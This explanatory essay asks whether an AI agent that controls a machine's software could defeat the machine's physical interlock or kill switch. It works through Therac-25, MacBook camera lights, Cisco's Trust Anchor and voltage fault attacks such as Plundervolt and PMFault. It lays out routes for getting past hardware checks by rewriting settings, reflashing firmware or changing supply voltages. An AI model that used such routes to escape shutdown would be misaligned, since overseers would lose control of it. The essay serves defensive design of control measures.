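# Can software running on controlled hardware subvert a physical interlock?

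## What a physical interlock is and how code can reach it

A physical interlock is a device that blocks or stops an action unless a safety condition holds, whatever the machine's software does. For example, a microwave oven stops producing microwaves when someone opens the door, and nothing on the control panel changes that. Lifts, chemical plants and radiotherapy machines depend on larger interlocks. Interlocks are older than computer control, but most of these machines now contain computers, and so do many of their interlocks. Whether a program can defeat its own machine's interlock therefore depends on how much of the interlock it can reach. The same question arises for the AI kill switches proposed by politicians and company leaders, which Hall describes in *What even is an AI kill switch?*

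### Basic terms

US federal regulations (eCFR) define a microwave oven's safety interlock as a device or system of devices "intended to prevent generation of microwave energy when access to the cavity is possible", the cavity being the space where the food goes. The interlock allows an action, generating microwaves, only under a condition, that nobody can reach inside. According to the FDA's *Microwave Ovens* page, the federal standard requires every oven to have two independent interlock systems that stop the microwaves the moment someone releases the latch or opens the door. The second interlock adds much less protection than it seems to if a single event can disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

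An emergency stop, unlike an interlock, needs a person to operate it. The AI researcher Mark Nitzberg told Hall that in a factory it is "one big switch", which shuts off all the machines. A trip automatically stops a machine or cuts its power when a limit is passed. HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, groups trips, interlocks and emergency shutdown as protection, and lists them separately from alarms and ordinary process control. Process control keeps a plant within its normal operating limits, while protection detects the start of a hazard and ends it.

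Suppose a chemical vessel must not exceed a certain pressure. A valve lets the raw material in. A spring pushes the valve shut, and an electromagnet holds it open against the spring for as long as current flows. The current runs through a pressure switch on the vessel. If the pressure passes the limit, the switch opens, the current stops and the spring shuts the valve. The same thing happens if a wire breaks or the power fails. This design is fail-safe, meaning that a fault or loss of power leaves the machine in its safe state. This kind of fail-safe circuit, which must carry current for the machine to run, is called de-energise-to-trip. It causes some needless shutdowns. A circuit that needs current to trip avoids those, but a broken wire disables it, and nobody may notice until the vessel exceeds its pressure limit and the valve stays open.

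An attacker who interrupts a de-energise-to-trip circuit only stops the machine. To keep the machine running past its limit, the attacker has to keep current flowing in a circuit that the pressure switch has opened, which is much harder to do through software. In some processes, however, losing power would itself spread the danger, for example by stopping a cooling pump, so the protective equipment needs its own power supply.

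### The five parts of an interlock

An interlock consists of a sensor, some decision logic, an actuator, a power supply and settings. In the simplest devices, one object can serve as several of these parts. A door switch wired directly into the supply line, for example, is sensor, logic and actuator together. In complicated machines, the parts may be separate boxes from separate manufacturers. In either case, the questions to ask about each part are whether the controlled computer can write to it, shares hardware with it, or can change what it measures.

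The sensor turns the safety condition into a signal. A plain mechanical switch has no memory to write to, but a digital sensor often contains firmware, the program stored inside a hardware component that makes it work, and there may be a way to replace it. If one sensor serves both the ordinary controls and the interlock, a single wrong reading affects both. The easiest risk to overlook is that software can change what the sensor measures. A computer that drives a motor can move the object whose position the sensor reports, and a computer that runs a fan can change the temperature at a nearby thermometer. This is sometimes harmless, because the sensor correctly reports a real change. It becomes a problem when the computer can change conditions at the sensor without changing them at the point of danger.

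Decision logic compares the signal with the limit. It may consist only of wired relays, which have no program to change. Many industrial plants instead use a safety controller, a separate computer whose only task is to shut down the process when readings become dangerous. It shares no hardware with the computer that runs the process, but it has its own software, which an attacker can reach if a network connects the two, as the Triton malware showed. The weakest arrangement runs the logic on the same computer that the interlock is meant to restrain, because anyone who controls that computer can rewrite or skip the check.

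The actuator, such as a relay, valve or brake, stops the machine. Its position in the circuit matters more than the type of component. If the computer's command and the interlock's contact are in series, the machine runs only when both permit it, so the computer alone can stop the machine but cannot make it run. If the interlock instead sends a request to the computer, which then switches off the power, software sits between the hardware sensor and the hardware relay, and the interlock works only if that software does.

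Software can also affect an interlock through a shared power supply, a route that gets less attention. Many modern computers can adjust voltages by command, and any change the computer makes to the shared supply can reach the interlock. A de-energise-to-trip circuit will trip if it loses power altogether. If the voltage only sags or drifts, the outcome is less certain, because logic chips running outside their rated conditions can produce wrong outputs without stopping.

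Settings are everything adjustable, including the limit, the delay before a trip, and whether the interlock is active. They are listed separately because a wrong limit can let a machine run into danger even when the sensor, logic and relay all work. The indicator light on some older MacBook cameras failed in roughly this way. Code cannot change a limit that a technician sets with a screwdriver, but it can change a limit stored in memory if it can write to that memory.

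### The Therac-20 and the Therac-25

Two radiotherapy machines from the 1970s and 1980s contained the same programming error, but it injured people on only one of them. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the case from lawsuits and the files of US and Canadian regulators.

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) and the French company CGR made the Therac-20 by adding a minicomputer, for convenience, to an older accelerator that already worked without one. The accelerator kept its hardware interlocks, including independent circuits that monitored the electron beam. AECL then designed the Therac-25 by itself, around the computer. It decided not to duplicate all the existing hardware safety mechanisms because the computer could monitor the machine. The remaining hardware interlocks could remove power after a hardware malfunction, but they didn't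 protect against working hardware following a faulty program's commands. AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 apparently excluded software errors. It gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy, without justifying the figure.

Both machines could treat a patient with electrons or X-rays, and having two modes created the danger. In X-ray mode, the electron beam hits a metal target, and the resulting X-rays pass through a cone-shaped filter that evens them out and absorbs most of them. The beam current therefore has to be about 100 times higher than in electron mode. On the Therac-25, a turntable rotated the right equipment into the beam for each mode. If the beam was strong and the turntable was in the wrong place, the patient would receive something close to the raw beam. The computer both moved the turntable and checked its position by reading three small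 switches. Earlier machines of this type had used electromechanical interlocks for that check.

In March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-ray, a common mistake, and quickly changed it to "e" for electron. As Leveson and Turner explain, the program took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and missed any correction the operator finished within that time. One routine had already set the beam for X-rays, and another positioned the turntable for electrons. The software appears not to have checked that the two matched. The screen showed that 6 of 202 units of dose had been delivered, and the operator, who was used to the machine pausing for trivial reasons, pressed the key to continue. Later simulations put the patient's dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, although his doctors had prescribed 180. He died five months after the accident. Three weeks after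 the first accident, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died on 1 May.

Two protections were in place at Tyler, and neither was adequate. The beam was too intense for the radiation detectors to measure, so they saturated and indicated a low dose. The automatic shutoff waited for three high readings in a row and took 0.3 second, which was longer than the overdose took. An interlock has to act before the harm is done, so even a short delay may make it ineffective.

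Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had a Therac-20 that students trained on. Its fuses blew and its breakers tripped whenever a new class arrived, sometimes three times a week, and then the trouble stopped for months. After hearing about Tyler, Borger tried the odd ways beginners edit a prescription and found that certain sequences coincided with the blown fuses. The cause was the same software error as at Tyler. AECL had reused software from the older machine. Leveson and Turner write that the bug was "just a nuisance" on the Therac-20 because independent protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

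The last known accident, at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, had a different cause. It is more instructive for interlocks because the machine did have a position check, implemented in software. The program used a counter to record whether it still needed to check the turntable, and any value except zero meant yes. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press "set" at such a moment, and the beam came on with the turntable in a position meant only for using a lamp to line up the patient, where there was no radiation detector. Leveson and Turner estimate that the patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. He already had terminal cancer, and he died in April of complications related to the overdose.

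Six known overdoses occurred on the eleven Therac-25s between June 1985 and January 1987. The Therac-25 and the Therac-20 differed in more than their interlocks, so comparing them is not a controlled experiment. Leveson and Turner also warn against blaming any single cause, and list poor follow-up of reported incidents, weak software practice and unrealistic risk estimates as other factors. Still, both machines had the same bug, and the circuits that made it harmless on the Therac-20 are known. Those circuits also masked the bug so well that nobody traced the Therac-20's blown fuses to software until patients had died on the Therac-25.

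After an overdose at Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL suspected one of the turntable switches. It revised the switch signals and the software that read them, then claimed that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a position sensor independent of the computer, and the Canadian radiation regulator asked for an independent interlock. Leveson and Turner report that AECL did not install one at that time. They think software probably caused the Hamilton overdose too, which would mean that AECL's change to the switch signals fixed a part that had not failed.

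The FDA concluded after Yakima that software alone could not assure safe operation. The final plan of July 1987 included a hardware circuit that stops the beam after a single overly strong pulse. According to Leveson and Turner, this circuit has a fixed threshold, acts independently of the software, and can be reset only by administrative staff. The computer therefore cannot change the circuit's logic, its settings or its path to the actuator, whereas the machine's original software had a routine for changing interlock limits. But the circuit still takes its signal from the radiation detectors, and the computer moves the turntable that carries them. This dependence is probably the best argument for a separate turntable interlock. The FDA insisted on one, even though an AECL manager maintained that the changes already planned would have prevented the Yakima accident.

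Leveson (2017) revisited the case thirty years later in *The Therac-25* and wrote that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them. The same complaint appears in the 1993 article in nearly the same words.

### The threat model

The Therac errors were accidents that happened only when an operator triggered them by chance. An agent that wanted to get past an interlock could search for such errors and trigger them on purpose. Hardware that has withstood years of random bugs has shown some reliability, but it may not withstand a deliberate attack.

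The agent controls all the software on the machine, including the operating system, applications, drivers and any firmware that software can rewrite. It can issue every command the machine accepts and send messages to any device on the same network. It cannot touch the hardware, so it cannot open the case, solder a wire, swap a chip, tape down a door switch or move a thermometer. It also has no human helper on site. Persuading a technician to bridge a contact may well be a realistic danger, but that is a failure of people and procedures, and we would learn little from it about whether code can defeat a circuit.

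The distinction between physical access and software control matters because published attacks on hardware include both. In fault injection, researchers disturb a chip's physical conditions to make it compute a wrong result. Some use laboratory equipment attached to the chip, which shows that the chip is vulnerable to someone at the device but leaves open whether a program could do the same. Others use only controls that the manufacturer built in for software, such as a command that changes the supply voltage, and an agent could use those too. An agent that controls a robot arm within reach of the switch can also touch hardware, so everything within the arm's reach has to be counted as exposed.

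We can reasonably assume that the agent is skilled. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published by the British government's AI testing body on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help and with their cyber safeguards off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws across a range of targets, but recorded no successful attack on a fully hardened one. These evaluations tested the models' ability to break into software, and the threat model already assumes the agent controls all the software on the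 machine. The agent would still need that skill to find a route from the software into the interlock.

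## Interlocks whose settings the controlled computer can change

People call an interlock hard-wired when its signal travels along a wire and not through a program. The term describes only the connection. The chip at the end of the wire may have hundreds of settings, and one of them may determine whether the chip responds to the wire at all. A computer that can change that setting can disable the interlock without altering the wiring. Researchers have demonstrated this on a laptop's camera light and on a chip that Cisco, the network equipment maker, built to stop tampered software from starting.

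### The camera light on older MacBooks

The light beside a laptop camera acts as a small interlock if the camera can record only while the light is on. In 2008 the Lower Merion School District gave each of its students a MacBook with remote administration software, and over the next 18 months school officials captured more than 30,000 images through the webcams. The first sign was the green light, which flashed briefly whenever the software took a picture. The light worked as designed, but *iSeeYou* (Brocker and Checkoway, 2014) showed that a program on the same computers could have kept it off.

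Apple's iSight camera contained an image sensor and a microcontroller, a small processor that ran the camera and passed its pictures to the computer. One output line from the microcontroller was connected to both the sensor's standby input and the circuit driving the light. A standby signal on this line stopped the sensor from sending pictures and turned off the light, and removing the signal reversed both. Even malicious firmware on the microcontroller should therefore have been unable to turn off the light while keeping the sensor running.

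The weakness was in the sensor. Some of its several hundred configuration registers, which are small stores that hold a chip's settings, determined whether the standby signal had any effect. Brocker and Checkoway changed those settings so that the sensor kept sending pictures regardless of the signal. The wiring still worked, but the standby line now controlled only the light, so the light no longer showed whether the sensor was sending pictures.

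Only the microcontroller could change the sensor's settings, so the researchers had to run their own code on it. The microcontroller had no permanent storage for its firmware and loaded a copy from the computer whenever the camera powered up. It also accepted replacement firmware at any later time from any program running outside Apple's App Sandbox, a set of restrictions that applied to software from the Mac App Store but to little other software. An attacker needed neither administrator rights nor physical access.

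The flaw affected the built-in iSight in the iMac G5 and in early Intel-based iMacs, MacBooks and MacBook Pros, until roughly 2008. Brocker and Checkoway made no claim about later cameras. They reported the problem to Apple in July 2013, about five years after Apple had stopped using the design. They write that Apple employees followed up several times but did not tell them of any planned fix. The finding is narrow, but it contradicted a common belief that the light could not be disabled. On a forum for people who spy through other people's webcams, the researchers found users complaining that nobody could do it because the light was "built into the hardware".

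On computers already sold, no camera firmware could block requests to replace it, because the microcontroller's own circuitry handled them. Brocker and Checkoway instead wrote an operating system extension that intercepted the requests. It stopped ordinary programs, but the researchers acknowledged that an attacker with administrator rights could remove it, so it offers no protection against an agent that controls the operating system. Only different hardware would have stopped attackers both with and without administrator rights.

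For new cameras, Brocker and Checkoway sketched several ways of wiring the light that differ in how much they depend on the sensor's settings. The light can share a control line with the power supply of the part of the sensor that captures the image. Without power, that part captures nothing, whatever the settings. The light can also share the sensor's reset line, though this adds a slight delay while the camera sets the sensor up again after each reset. Or the timing signals that the sensor emits as it sends each frame can drive the light. Brocker and Checkoway advise care with this design because the sensor's settings can often change what those signals mean, in which case the light would have the same flaw as the iSight's.

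The researchers also recommended storing the firmware inside the camera at the factory, choosing a microcontroller that can refuse unauthorised replacements, and accepting only updates with a valid cryptographic signature. These measures are still needed when the light is secure, because replacing the firmware also let the researchers make the camera imitate a keyboard. A program confined to a virtual machine, a simulated computer meant to be isolated from the real one, could then type commands into the real one.

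Thinkst's *Lights Out* (2024), the abstract of a conference talk, describes a similar weakness in a few classic ThinkPad laptops, where malicious software could rewrite the webcam's firmware and then switch the light off during recording. Some manufacturers openly let users control the light through software, as Logitech did with the QuickCam Pro 9000. Brocker and Checkoway call this a very bad idea because malware gets whatever control the user has.

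### Cisco's boot-checking chip

Cisco's Trust Anchor module could stop a machine from running, whereas an indicator light only warns people. Cisco introduced the module in 2013 and used it in routers, switches and firewalls for companies and governments. Each time such a device starts, the module checks the software that the main processor is about to run. If someone has altered that software, the module halts and restarts the processor through a wire to its reset pin. In effect, the module is an interlock that lets the machine start only if its boot software is unaltered.

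Red Balloon Security reported in *Thrangrycat* (2019) that an attacker could switch this protection off permanently. Cisco had built the module from a field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be configured after manufacture. At every start, the chip loads a configuration file, called a bitstream, that determines how its parts connect. The chip was separate from the main processor and ran none of its software. But according to Red Balloon Security, the bitstream was stored unprotected in flash memory, where software with full administrator rights on the main processor could alter it. At the next start, the module would load circuits that no longer performed the check. The attacker could also block any later update to the module, including Cisco's own repair.

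Red Balloon Security demonstrated the attack on a single model, the ASR 1001-X router. Cisco's list of affected products covered more than 100 product families, and Red Balloon said tens of millions of devices were potentially affected. *Defeating Cisco Trust Anchor* (Kataria, Housley and colleagues, 2019) argues that reliable remote attacks were feasible on every module built with one particular FPGA family. Cisco (2019) pointed out in its advisory that an attacker would have to research each hardware platform and develop a separate exploit for it, though much of the research process would carry over. The two claims are compatible because the products shared the same design weakness.

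According to the advisory, an attacker needed administrator access to the device, a way into its underlying operating system, and an exploit for that platform. The attacker did not have to open the case. CERT Coordination Center's *Cisco Trust Anchor module (TAm) improperly checks code and Cisco IOS XE* (2019), a public vulnerability note, adds that a second flaw, in the web interface of some Cisco software, allowed a logged-in remote user to run commands with full rights. By combining the two flaws, an attacker could reach the module over a network.

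Those conditions matter a good deal to a company worried about outsiders, but much less in judging the module as an interlock. The module was meant to catch tampering with the boot software, and anyone who can tamper with that software will often have administrator rights already. An agent that controls everything running on the router meets every condition except having the exploit, which it would have to develop.

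Cisco published its advisory on 13 May 2019, the day Red Balloon disclosed the flaw. Cisco offered no workaround but promised free software fixes, scheduled product by product over the following months. For most products, the fix required reprogramming a low-level hardware component on site, and a failure partway through could leave the device unusable and in need of replacement. Cisco knew of demonstration code for the ASR 1001-X but had no indication that the code was public, and knew of no malicious use of the flaw.

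Cisco blamed an improper check in the code that manages updates to the FPGA, so in its view a correct check removes the vulnerability. Red Balloon blamed the hardware design and thought it unlikely that any software patch would fully resolve the problem. They disagree about whether a processor should have any way to change the configuration of the chip that restrains it. A corrected check closes the route Red Balloon found, but the module then stays independent only if the check contains no other mistakes. Red Balloon's diagnosis seems better for an interlock that has to withstand its own machine's software.

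The reprogrammable chip that made the attack possible also let Cisco repair devices without replacing them. Fixed circuits would have resisted this attack, but any mistake in them would have stayed until someone replaced the hardware. That risk is easier to accept for a simple interlock, because a designer can test a handful of logic gates exhaustively before manufacture. A module that verifies software is harder to get right the first time, so its designers have more reason to want a way to update it.

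### Management controllers and batteries

Most servers contain a management controller, a small separate computer that controls the server's power, fans and firmware. Administrators use it to restart a server whose operating system has stopped responding. It is an appealing off-switch because it can cut the power without relying on the main processor. However, it also has a network connection and runs its own firmware, which has bugs.

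Brocker and Checkoway cite Farmer's study of weaknesses in the standard interface to management controllers. They note that a management controller has direct access to the main system and operates independently of it, which makes attacks on it extremely powerful and difficult to detect. They also observe that the designers of such auxiliary processors often seem not to have appreciated the security implications of the interfaces they built. That judgment is more than a decade old and does not establish that any particular controller sold today is weak, but the structural problem remains. Many servers let software on the main processor communicate with the management controller so that administrators can configure it or update its firmware remotely. If an agent on the main processor can use that channel to replace the controller's firmware, the controller's separate chip and power supply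 no longer make it an independent off-switch. The agent could then do everything the controller can, which on some boards includes changing the processor's voltage.

Laptop batteries have the same arrangement on a smaller scale. A battery pack contains a controller that helps keep charging within safe limits, and the laptop can exchange messages with it. Brocker and Checkoway report that the security researcher Charlie Miller unlocked the controller in Apple laptop batteries from the computer and changed its settings and firmware. They say this makes it possible to overcharge the battery until it overheats and potentially catches fire. They don't report that Miller started a fire, and other safeguards in the pack might have prevented one. A thermal cut-out like those in some laser printers, for example, has no setting that the computer can change.

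### Who can write to each component

All of these interlocks fail the test of whether the controlled computer can write to any part of the interlock. Applying the test requires a list of every component on the signal's path whose state affects the outcome. If the computer can write to even one of them, the interlock fails. On the iSight, software could not change the wire or the circuit that drove the light, but any program could defeat the light by reprogramming the microcontroller, which could change the sensor's settings. The list also includes components that only store another component's configuration, as the flash memory in Cisco's routers did. A circuit diagram may show such a memory without indicating that it is part of the interlock.

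Access checks belong on the list too. If a chip accepts only firmware signed by the manufacturer, the manufacturer can rewrite it, and so can anyone who steals the signing key or finds a mistake in the code that verifies signatures. This is much safer than accepting firmware from any program, and it is enough for many purposes. It is still less secure than a chip that nobody can rewrite, because an agent that controls the computer can keep submitting files to the verifier to look for a mistake.

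Even a component made for protection can depend on a setting. Many flash memory chips have a write-protect pin that a manufacturer can permanently connect to the protective state. On many of these chips, the pin only locks the settings that specify which part of the memory is protected. If the manufacturer connects the pin but leaves the protected area empty, software can still rewrite the whole memory, even though the circuit board looks right.

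Hand-operated switches can be just as misleading. The small plastic "lock" slider on the edge of an SD memory card has no electrical connection to the card's memory, although it looks like a mechanical safeguard. A switch in the card reader detects the slider's position, and the reader or the computer is then supposed to refuse to write. A computer running altered software may therefore be able to write to a locked card.

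Now suppose that a laptop has a slider that disconnects the camera's power line, which no program on the laptop can reconnect. The two sliders might feel identical, but you can tell them apart by asking what would happen if all the software ignored the switch. A microphone's mute button or a machine's emergency-stop button may break the circuit or only send a request, and the label rarely makes clear which.

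### Designs with nothing left to configure

Apple's later laptops include a microphone interlock that software can do very little to change. 9to5Mac (2018) reported that the security guide for Apple's T2 chip, a separate security processor, described a disconnect that cuts off the microphone when the lid closes, to prevent a hacker from listening through a closed laptop. Apple left the camera connected because the closed lid blocks its view completely.

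In the circuit described in Apple's *Hardware microphone disconnect*, one or more sensors detect that the lid has closed, for example by magnetism or hinge angle, and send a signal directly to simple logic that nobody can reprogram. After a delay of up to half a second, the logic disables either the lines that carry data from the microphone to the main chip or an input that the microphone needs to work, such as its clock signal. An eavesdropper gains almost nothing from half a second of audio, though the same delay would be far too long for an interlock on the Therac-25's beam.

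The iSight failed through settings in a component that otherwise worked. Some lid sensors need calibration, so they also have settings and could have had the same weakness. Apple writes that it sets these values during production and that the calibration process then irreversibly locks the sensitive ones. The sensor's limits are therefore fixed before a customer runs any program on the laptop.

Apple says its microphone disconnect prevents any software from turning on the microphone while the lid is closed, even the T2 chip's firmware or software with full control of the operating system. That is nearly the threat model of an agent that controls everything except the hardware. Apple describes the disconnect as "implemented in hardware alone" on all its laptops with Apple's own processors and on most of those with the T2, including every T2 laptop from 2019 on. The wording implies that on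 a few early T2 models the disconnect also relied on something else, presumably firmware.

Apple has published less about the camera light that replaced the iSight's. Apple's *Don't close your MacBook, MacBook Air, or MacBook Pro with a cover* says that the camera cannot activate without the light also turning on, but it doesn't explain the mechanism. A more detailed account comes from an anonymous discussion on Hacker News, where a commenter called varenc guessed that the light still relied on firmware logic. Another, axoltl, claimed to have been Apple's security architect for the feature and replied that Apple had redesigned it in response to Brocker and Checkoway's work. In axoltl's account, no firmware is involved, and a custom power chip supplies the light whenever the camera sensor has any power. The chip also keeps the light on for about three seconds after even a single frame and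 enforces a minimum brightness, so that software cannot make the light too dim or too brief to notice.

If that account is accurate, Apple chose a design close to the power-line one that Brocker and Checkoway had suggested. Nobody in the discussion could confirm it, and one commenter complained that no outside researcher had examined the hardware. axoltl agreed that an independent check would be welcome. TidBITS's *What’s New in Apple’s Platform Security Guide* argues that Apple's security descriptions can generally be trusted because researchers and criminals constantly examine its products and would expose a false claim. That argument has some merit, but scrutiny is better at eventually exposing false claims than at catching design mistakes early. The iSight's designers had approved its light too, and its flaw became public only years after the last affected machines went on sale.

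Apple's 2026 MacBook Neo has no separate camera light and instead draws a green dot on the screen, which a program with enough control of the screen might draw over. Apple's *Mac on-screen camera indicator light* states that system software and dedicated parts of the processor together prevent untrusted software from engaging the camera without visibly lighting the indicator, even if that software has full control of the operating system's core. Daring Fireball's *Apple Exclaves and the Secure Design of the MacBook Neo’s On-Screen Camera* (2026) quotes the developer Guilherme Rambo, who explains that a small isolated operating system puts the dot directly onto the display hardware and communicates with the main operating system only through a very limited set of requests. Rambo judges the result "almost as secure" as a hardware light and adds that, unlike a camera light, it also covers the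 microphone. Daring Fireball's writer had first assumed that the on-screen dot was much less secure, but withdrew that view.

Applying the test to the Neo explains the "almost". Apple's promise about the closed-lid microphone covers all software and firmware, but its promise about the dot covers only untrusted software. The dot therefore still depends on some trusted code, and is reliable only while nobody else can change that code or exploit an error in it. An attacker who takes over macOS still has to break into the isolated system, which is probably much harder than anything Brocker and Checkoway had to do. If Apple's description is right, the microphone circuit runs no program that an attacker could break into.

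## Faults caused through voltage and clock control

An interlock with no settings left to change still needs electrical power, and any digital logic in it usually needs a clock signal. Many modern processors let software adjust their supply voltage and clock speed. Since 2017, researchers have used those adjustments to make processors compute wrong results, a form of fault injection that requires no physical access to the machine. Their main targets were trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor meant to stay secure even if the operating system is hostile. A trusted execution environment is not an interlock, but its designers had a similar task because they had to keep one part of a machine reliable while an attacker controlled the software around it.

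### Why low voltage or a fast clock causes errors

A processor works in steps, and a clock signal marks each step with a tick. At one tick, a register releases a stored value. The value passes through a chain of logic gates, which might add or multiply it, and a second register captures the result at the next tick. The first register needs a moment to release its value (the register delay), the gates need time to work (the logic delay), and the result has to hold steady briefly before the second register captures it (the setup time). The result is reliable only if all three fit between two ticks:

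clock period ≥ register delay + logic delay at the current voltage + setup time

*Do Not Trust Power Management* (Le Gonidec, Méndez Real and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks that work through power controls, treats the register delay and the setup time as constant. That leaves two ways to break the condition: speeding up the clock, which shortens the period, and lowering the voltage, which lengthens the logic delay because transistors switch more slowly.

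Whether a voltage is too low for a chip to work reliably depends on the clock speed. In an invented example, the clock period is 10 units of time, the register delay is 1, the logic delay is 7 and the setup time is 1. The total is 9, which leaves 1 unit to spare. If someone lowers the voltage until the logic takes 9 units, the total rises to 11, and the second register may capture an old bit instead of the new one. Shortening the clock period to 8 at the original voltage has the same effect, because the total is still 9. At the lower voltage, lengthening the period to 12 makes the chip reliable again.

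A simpler operation on the same chip has logic that needs 3 units at the normal voltage and about 4 at the lower one. Its total is only about 6, so it still gives the right answer. An undervolted chip, one running below the voltage it needs at its clock speed, may therefore keep running. The slowest operations fail first, and the program continues with a wrong number. In *Plundervolt*, Murdock, Oswald and colleagues (2020) found that multiplications were among the easiest operations to disturb on Intel processors. They suspect, but are not certain, that multiplications have longer signal paths.

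Measurements on other chips fit the condition. In *Chypnosis* (2025), researchers lowered the voltage of an FPGA, the kind of reconfigurable chip that Cisco used in its boot-checking module. As the voltage fell, fast clocks failed before slower ones. *SoK* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to fault injection, cites experiments in which clock and voltage disturbances produced identical faults.

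An attacker who wants wrong results has to lower the voltage enough to cause errors but not enough to crash the whole system, and that range can be narrow. Le Gonidec and colleagues report that researchers could not reach it on AMD's Zen processors because the voltage changed in steps that were too coarse. Murdock and colleagues were surprised at how differently several Intel processors with the same model number responded. On a machine with a fail-safe interlock, an attacker who misjudges the range will often just stop the machine.

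### Why software has this control

Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo (2017) explain in *CLKscrew* that the power a chip uses for switching is proportional to its clock speed multiplied by the square of its voltage. Halving the clock speed alone halves this power, but a task then takes twice as long and uses about the same energy. A slower clock saves energy mainly by allowing a lower voltage. If the voltage falls by a tenth, the switching energy for each task falls by almost a fifth. This extends battery life in phones and reduces electricity and cooling bills in data centres.

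The operating system helps adjust the processor's speed and voltage because it tracks how busy the processor is, which Tang and colleagues give as one reason hardware alone cannot manage the adjustments well. Manufacturers define safe pairs of speed and voltage, and ordinary power-management software chooses among them. On many chips, however, software with high enough privileges could also set the two values separately, and the hardware did not block unsafe pairs. Some of this control was meant for customers such as gamers, who like to run processors above their official speed.

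Tang and colleagues attribute the weakness to a series of sensible design decisions that ignored security, rather than a particular bug. An engineer could therefore check the regulator, clock circuit and driver against their specifications and find each correct.

### CLKSCREW and VoltJockey on phones

Tang and colleagues carried out CLKSCREW, the first published attack of this kind to cause faults, on a Nexus 6 phone. The phone's Qualcomm processor used TrustZone, Arm's technology for trusted execution environments, which runs sensitive code on the same processor cores as everything else. The attackers needed a malicious driver in the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, but no physical access. By running the clock too fast for the voltage, they extracted a secret encryption key from TrustZone. They also used a fault to disrupt TrustZone's signature check, so that it loaded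 an application they had signed themselves.

In the signature attack, about one attempt in five corrupted the intended data, and about one in 65 produced the exact error the researchers needed. Those odds are good enough for an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed. They would be much worse against an interlock that trips at the first sign of an error and stays tripped until a person resets it, as the beam-stopping circuit added to the Therac-25 did.

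Tang and colleagues reported the problem to the chip and phone makers, who reproduced the fault within three weeks and began working on mitigations. Arm later advised manufacturers not to let the kernel control clock and voltage directly and independently, and to have trusted firmware check each requested combination. Le Gonidec and colleagues found no public document showing that any manufacturer had followed this advice.

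In 2019, Qiu and colleagues published VoltJockey, an attack that lowered the voltage instead of raising the clock speed. *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2021) describes their demonstration, also on a Nexus 6. The attack required root access (full administrator rights over the operating system). They recovered an encryption key from the protected side of the processor and made it load an unsigned application. They reported success rates of 2.2% for the key and 4.6% for the signature check, and never released their code.

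Voltage regulators act more slowly than clock circuits, so undervolting is less precise than overclocking. But Le Gonidec and colleagues note that undervolting is reportedly harder to prevent. For TrustZone, the remedy was again Arm's advice to manufacturers. Qiu's group later applied the method to Intel processors, and Intel did publish a fix.

### Plundervolt and V0LTpwn on Intel processors

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) is a trusted execution environment that lets an application keep code and data in a sealed area called an enclave. Intel intended enclaves to stay secure even if an untrusted cloud provider owned the computer. SGX encrypts enclave data in main memory and checks it for changes. When researchers tried Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby rows, the check detected the changes and the whole system halted. According to Murdock and colleagues,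 people therefore considered enclaves immune to fault attacks.

Plundervolt caused errors inside the processor, where memory encryption gives no protection. An attacker with root access used an undocumented voltage control to disturb calculations in an enclave. The researchers recovered secret keys from two widely used encryption methods, in one case from a single faulty signature.

Murdock and colleagues showed that undervolting could make correct enclave code misuse memory. This is the most important result for interlocks, and it does not involve encryption. Programs often multiply to work out where an item is stored in memory, though that multiplication may not appear in the source code. If the product is wrong, a program with no bugs can use the wrong address. A safety check that runs on the same processor is exposed to the same kind of error, and a review of its code would not find the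 problem.

*V0LTpwn* (Kenjar, Frassetto and colleagues, 2019) independently reported a similar attack, also with root access and no physical access. It changed the results of calculations inside enclaves on several generations of Intel processor. The processors' extensive circuitry for detecting and correcting hardware errors did not stop the attack, though it was part of the reason earlier researchers had thought such attacks unlikely on desktop and server processors. The processor kept executing instructions but produced wrong results. A watchdog timer, which stops a machine unless it receives a regular signal, might detect a crash, but a program that miscalculates can still send the signal on time.

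Intel disclosed the vulnerability on 10 December 2019 and released firmware that locks the voltage to its default settings. Intel (2019) lists sixth- to tenth-generation Core processors and several Xeon server models as affected when SGX is enabled. In the advisory, which it last reviewed in May 2026, Intel says it knows of no real-world use of the vulnerability. An enclave's owner can check remotely that the processor has the fix, through a procedure called attestation.

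The phone and Intel attacks both worked because the trusted and untrusted sides used the same power and clock, even though a barrier kept programs on each side from reading the other's data. *Physical and Software Based Fault Injection Attacks Against TEEs in Mobile Devices* (2024) describes how commands from the untrusted side of both TrustZone and SGX systems changed the voltage or clock of the core running the trusted code.

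### PMFault and damage to server processors

Intel's fix closed one way of changing the voltage. *PMFault* (Chen and Oswald, 2023) describes another on server motherboards. A separate regulator chip supplies the processor's voltage, and the processor sends requests to it over a dedicated connection. On a widely used Supermicro board, the X11SSL-CF, the regulator was also connected to a shared management bus, over which the board's management controller could send commands.

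An attacker with root access to the main processor could use the management controller to reach the regulator, without physical access or the controller's password. Chen and Oswald then caused the same errors in SGX enclaves as Plundervolt had, and Intel's fix did not prevent them. Of their 253 automated tests, 194 produced faults and 66 (26%) revealed a secret key. Attestation could not reveal the problem because it does not cover the management controller or its firmware.

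Raising the voltage did more lasting harm. Chen and Oswald destroyed a Xeon processor from software, repeated the experiment on an identical one, and then stopped for environmental and financial reasons. Software could turn off the regulator's protection against excessive current. The camera light on older MacBooks had failed in much the same way, through a setting that the attacker could change.

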